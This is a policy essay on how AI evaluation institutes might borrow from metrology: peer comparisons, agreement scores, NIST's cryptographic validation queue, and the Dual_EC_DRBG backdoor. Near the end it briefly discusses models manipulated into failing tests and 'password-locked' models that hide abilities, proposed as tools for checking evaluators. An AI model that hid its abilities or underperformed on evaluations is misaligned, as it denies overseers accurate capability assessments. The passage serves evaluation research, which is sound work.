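An institute at the top of its national chain has no better standard in its own country to check itself against, so it compares itself with its peers. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set the rules in *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), which the heads of the institutes signed. It is a technical agreement rather than a treaty, and it creates no legal rights or liabilities. By April 2015 it had 98 signatories and covered another 152 institutes,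 according to the *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) by the BIPM, the intergovernmental bureau that coordinates the work.

The main check is the key comparison:

1. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the important techniques in its field.
2. The participating institutes each measure the same thing, often an object that travels between them, and report a result with its uncertainty.
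3. The committee calculates a reference value from the results.
4. The BIPM publishes how far each institute was from the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference at a 95% level of confidence.

Regional groups run further comparisons for institutes that did not take part, and a few institutes join both so that the results can be linked. Institutes also list their services in a public database, with an uncertainty for each. Their peers review these entries and may visit to see the work.

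If a participating institute's result stays significantly off and the institute cannot explain why, the database records the deviation, and customers can see the entry. The institute then has to withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty. The arrangement has no fines.

Responsibility for a measurement "rests wholly with the institute making the measurements", so an institute can recognise a foreign certificate without guaranteeing it. A network of AI institutes could compare results on the same terms, and no member would be liable for another's mistakes.

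### Scoring two results for agreement

Laboratories commonly use a simple score to decide whether two results agree. They divide the difference between the results by the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties:

Agreement score = |result A − result B| ÷ √(uncertainty A² + uncertainty B²)

The uncertainties are at the 95% level. A score of 1 or less counts as agreement, and a higher score means the stated uncertainties probably do not explain the gap.

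Suppose two institutes test the same AI model on the same kind of task. One reports a success rate of 62% ± 6 and the other 54% ± 5, a difference of 8 percentage points. The combined uncertainty is the square root of 6² + 5², or about 7.8. Dividing the difference by the combined uncertainty gives a score of about 1.02, just above the limit of 1 for agreement.

This would justify an investigation but not an accusation, because even if both institutes had judged their uncertainties correctly, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4.5% of the time. If the second institute had reported ± 6 instead of ± 5, the score would have been 0.94 and the results would have counted as agreeing. An institute can therefore improve its score by overstating its uncertainty. The public database discourages this in metrology, because a large uncertainty makes an institute look less capable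 than its peers.

The formula also assumes that the two institutes' errors are independent. Random sampling alone would give an evaluator an uncertainty of roughly ± 6 with 250 questions and ± 5 with 380. If both institutes had used the same questions, luck in choosing them would have affected both equally, and an 8-point gap would be much more surprising than the score indicates. Sharing software could instead make their results agree more closely, because a scoring bug would affect both.

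### Whether AI evaluations have a stable quantity to compare

The score is only useful if both institutes are trying to measure the same thing. In one respect, this is easier to ensure for AI than for mass, because a model's weights are a file that institutes can copy exactly and check with a digital fingerprint, whereas a metal weight picks up dirt and wears away. A commercial model behind an online interface is less convenient, since the developer can change or withdraw it between the two institutes' tests.

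Capability is harder to define. A success rate depends on the wording of the questions, the tools the model can use, how long it can work, how many attempts it gets and who marks the answers. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was an open scientific question how far evaluations could bring out a system's full capabilities, and that its own methods had a long way to go. Evaluators who try too little will underestimate a model, while those who develop their prompts on the test tasks will overestimate it. AISI also said that future systems might be manipulated into failing particular tests.

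Metrology has a partial solution, because some of its quantities are defined only by an agreed measurement procedure. Engineers measure the Rockwell hardness of a metal by pressing a specified point into it with a specified force and measuring how deep it goes. A different point or force gives a different number. Under the 1999 arrangement, institutes compare their results in pairs when a measurement has no satisfactory reference value.

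An AI score can work like Rockwell hardness if institutes fix the model's fingerprint, the questions, the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the marking rules. *Best Practice* (2026), the July 2026 guidance from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a step toward this for automated tests of language models. According to AISI, it covers how the model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. The network's earlier joint tests also looked for differences in method.

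A score defined this way is reproducible, but it may not measure what governments care about. Two institutes could agree that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks under fixed conditions, while a criminal with better tools gets it to solve 70%. Evaluators therefore need a fixed test for comparing results and a more open-ended one to look for the most a model can do. Institutes can use the agreement score to compare results from the fixed test, but a higher result on the open-ended test may just mean that one team tried harder.

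Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because models may see the questions in training or improve until they answer nearly all of them correctly. Chemical reference materials, such as samples of known composition, need replacing too, because laboratories use them up. NIST makes these in batches and measures each new batch before selling it. AI institutes could likewise prepare new sets of questions and run each alongside the old set on several models before retiring the old one.

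### Germany's institute also assesses products

PTB is an exception to the usual division of work because it both keeps Germany's measurement standards and examines and certifies the designs of products such as scales, speed cameras and gambling machines. The main advantage is that the staff who understand a measurement best can judge whether an instrument makes it properly.

Several rules limit the conflict of interest. Under the EU's law on measuring instruments, a body that assesses them cannot design, make, supply or maintain them, or give advice that would threaten its independence. Its assessors' pay cannot depend on how many products they assess or on the results. Manufacturers can use approved bodies in other EU countries, so PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, has no monopoly. Inspectors from the German states, rather than PTB, check scales in use. PTB hosts the committee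 that has identified the technical rules since 2015, but it has only partial control over them because the committee also includes the states, industry and consumer groups.

These arrangements work well for scales, where a buyer can check the design by putting a known weight on the product, but they worked less well for voting machines. PTB examined machines made by the Dutch company Nedap before the German interior ministry approved them, and about two million people used them in the 2005 federal election. In 2006 Dutch and German researchers showed that someone with brief access to a machine could alter its results. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional because voters could not check the count without specialist knowledge. The court held that an official examination of sample machines could not make up for this.

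PTB's approval could not replace evidence that other people could check for themselves, even though PTB had no financial stake in Nedap and was not reviewing its own work. An AI institute that certified models would have the same limitation, however good its staff were.

### How NIST validates cryptography

NIST has a different arrangement for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and makes signatures. American federal agencies generally have to use modules that NIST's programme has validated. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the programme is a joint effort with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and has validated more than 5,000 modules.

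NIST and its Canadian partner decide whether to certify a module, but private laboratories run the tests. A company that wants a certificate hires a laboratory, which tests the module against the published standard and sends NIST its evidence with a signed recommendation. Officials from both governments review the evidence and send back questions, and the laboratory answers them or does more tests. When the officials are satisfied, they add the module to a public list, as NIST's *Modules In Process* explains.

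NIST still writes the programme's standard, reviews the laboratories' reports and, through a unit called NVLAP, accredits the laboratories. In an analysis of its relationships, NVLAP (2011) acknowledged that two other NIST programmes might create a perception of conflict of interest, but pointed out that it has its own name, logo and website banner. These help outsiders see who did what, but NVLAP and NIST's reviewers still belong to the same agency. The Canadian reviewers and the public list probably offer more protection against conflicts of interest.

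The laboratories also have a conflict of interest, because the company under test chooses and pays them. NIST's review is the main defence against a lenient laboratory and is also where the delays have built up.

### Waiting times at NIST

Celi, Calis and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, admit that reviews have historically struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* put the government's part of the wait for validation at 728 days in May 2024 for modules tested against the current standard. That month NIST announced interim validations, which involved a lighter review and expired sooner. Lawlor, presenting for a testing laboratory in October 2025, said that a typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year because of the queue, although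 testing took only two to four months.

Recent cases suggest that the wait has since shortened, by about half for the programming language Go. The dates in the table come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which records modules' progress on NIST's list, and from two suppliers' publications, Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) and Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026).

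| Module | Known progress | Time with NIST and in answering its comments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro security card | On the list by May 2025; final stage in June 2026 | At least 377 days, 301 of them in the first queue |
| Go programming language, first version | On the list by May 2025; certificate by May 2026 | About a year |
| Go programming language, next version | On the list by 6 May 2026; certificate in November | About six months |
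| SafeLogic's CryptoComply | Submitted 19 May 2026; answering comments in late November | More than six months, unfinished |

NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 contains 181 modules. Thirteen were waiting for a reviewer to start, and nine of those had joined the queue within the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been there since 2025. A laboratory has to pay NIST's fee before a review begins, so NIST may not be responsible for those long waits. The list gives only the date each module entered its current stage, so it does not show the total wait.

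Users wait longer than these figures suggest, because the figures count only the time after testing is complete. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, notes that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released software with the new quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later. Suppliers then had to build the validated version into their products. By December, only 14 of the 854 validation records Hurst examined covered the main new signature algorithm. An AI registry that served federal agencies might therefore find few validated products to use if it wanted to replace a weak algorithm quickly.

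Private laboratories increased testing, but every report still had to pass through one government office. AI institutes should be wary of copying that part of the programme. Even a six-month review would be too slow for AI, since OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in about three months in 2026. An institute could instead check a random sample of laboratories' reports after publication. This would catch some mistakes later, but it would not hold up the other laboratories.

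### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

NIST suffered much greater damage from a standard it developed with the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American government communications and intercepts other people's, so it can have an interest in both strong and weak cryptography.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step, the generator combined a secret internal number with Q to produce its output and with P to produce its next internal number. Anyone who knew the multiplier that turned Q into P could calculate the next internal number from about 32 bytes of output, then predict everything that followed, including secret keys.

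The standard included no proof that the points were chosen innocently. NIST could have required a public procedure for generating them, so that nobody would know the multiplier. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where Q had come from, and a colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly. NIST kept the method in the standard after two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference in 2007.

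NIST's validation programme did not catch the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG, because it checked that modules followed the standard. According to Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project, companies could generate their own, safer points, but only products with the published points could be validated. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) lists Dual_EC_DRBG among the flaws that validated modules carried.

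Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had written the standard and promoted it. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method. In December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody has published the multiplier or proved that the NSA had it, but few cryptographers now believe the design was innocent.

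NIST's outside advisory committee appointed seven experts to review what had happened, among them Ron Rivest, who had helped to devise the idea of software independence for voting. Their reports came out in July 2014. The committee's main recommendations were:

- NIST should develop standards openly and keep a public record of comments and how it dealt with them.
- It should hire more cryptographers and work more closely with outside researchers, so that it relied less on the NSA's expertise.
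- It could still ask for the NSA's advice, but it had to be able to judge that advice and reject it.
- It should ask for changes to its legal duty to consult the NSA if that duty got in the way.

NIST removed the method from its standard in 2015 and published new rules for developing standards in 2016, but trust recovered slowly. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, were opposing two new NSA ciphers at the international standards body ISO, and several cited the earlier affair. ISO dropped both ciphers the next year, although nobody had found a back door in them.

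AI institutes also work closely with security agencies. AISI gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the American centre tests models in classified environments. The agencies know a lot about cyberattacks, so their help improves the tests. But an agency might want a reference test to leave out an ability it wanted to use itself. An institute could reduce suspicion of this by publishing who proposed each part of a test and why. It could show secret questions to vetted reviewers from another country's institute instead of publishing them.

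### Reference tests for AI, with certification left to others

Since 2017, NIST has tested face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and published their accuracy for people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers can compare the results and decide which product is good enough. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) proposed that the American institute do something similar for the most advanced general-purpose models.

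An institute that followed the measurement model more fully would test fewer products itself and help private evaluators test more reliably. It could supply them with:

- A reference model, meaning a fixed open-weight model with a published fingerprint and scores that several institutes have agreed on. An evaluator that got a very different score would know that its own set-up was at fault.
- Marked transcripts, which evaluators could use to calibrate automatic scorers. AISI already calibrates its own against the marks of human experts.
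- Fresh questions, which the institute would replace in batches as they leaked or became too easy.
- Regular comparison rounds, with each evaluator's agreement score made public.

Accreditation bodies could use the comparison results when deciding which evaluators are competent, and other organisations would issue any certificates. The institute would need little round-the-clock staffing, and the comparisons would continue even if a government stopped developers from sharing new models.

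The main weakness is that an evaluator might reproduce the agreed score on an old model exactly and still lack the skill to find a dangerous ability in a new, more capable one. Reference models with hidden abilities would help. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which perform badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. An institute could send one to evaluators to see who can uncover the ability without the password. But an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be easier to find than one that nobody knows about.

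Some tests would also have to stay with the institutes. A government is unlikely to give private firms its best test questions on biological weapons, so the institute would both keep the reference test and be the only evaluator using it. Comparisons with trusted foreign institutes would then be the only outside check.

Leaving certification to private firms doesn't make it scientifically sound. AISI judged in 2024 that the science is "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. That judgement applies to any evaluator, and a commercial certifier would have more reason than AISI to overlook it. Agreement between institutes on fixed tests would be progress, but a certificate of safety would also require evidence that systems that pass those tests are unlikely to cause serious harm.

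For now, certificates could cover narrower claims, such as that a competent evaluator ran a named test on a model with a given fingerprint and got a given score. Buyers might still think they cover more. The blog 808bits describes this misunderstanding of NIST's cryptographic certificates, which cover one version of a module in one configuration and do not show that the product around it is secure. A sales engineer at one equipment supplier told the blog that more than 90% of customers who bought validated hardware switched off the validated mode. An AI certificate should at least state in plain words which model and settings it covers, and that it does not certify the model as safe.
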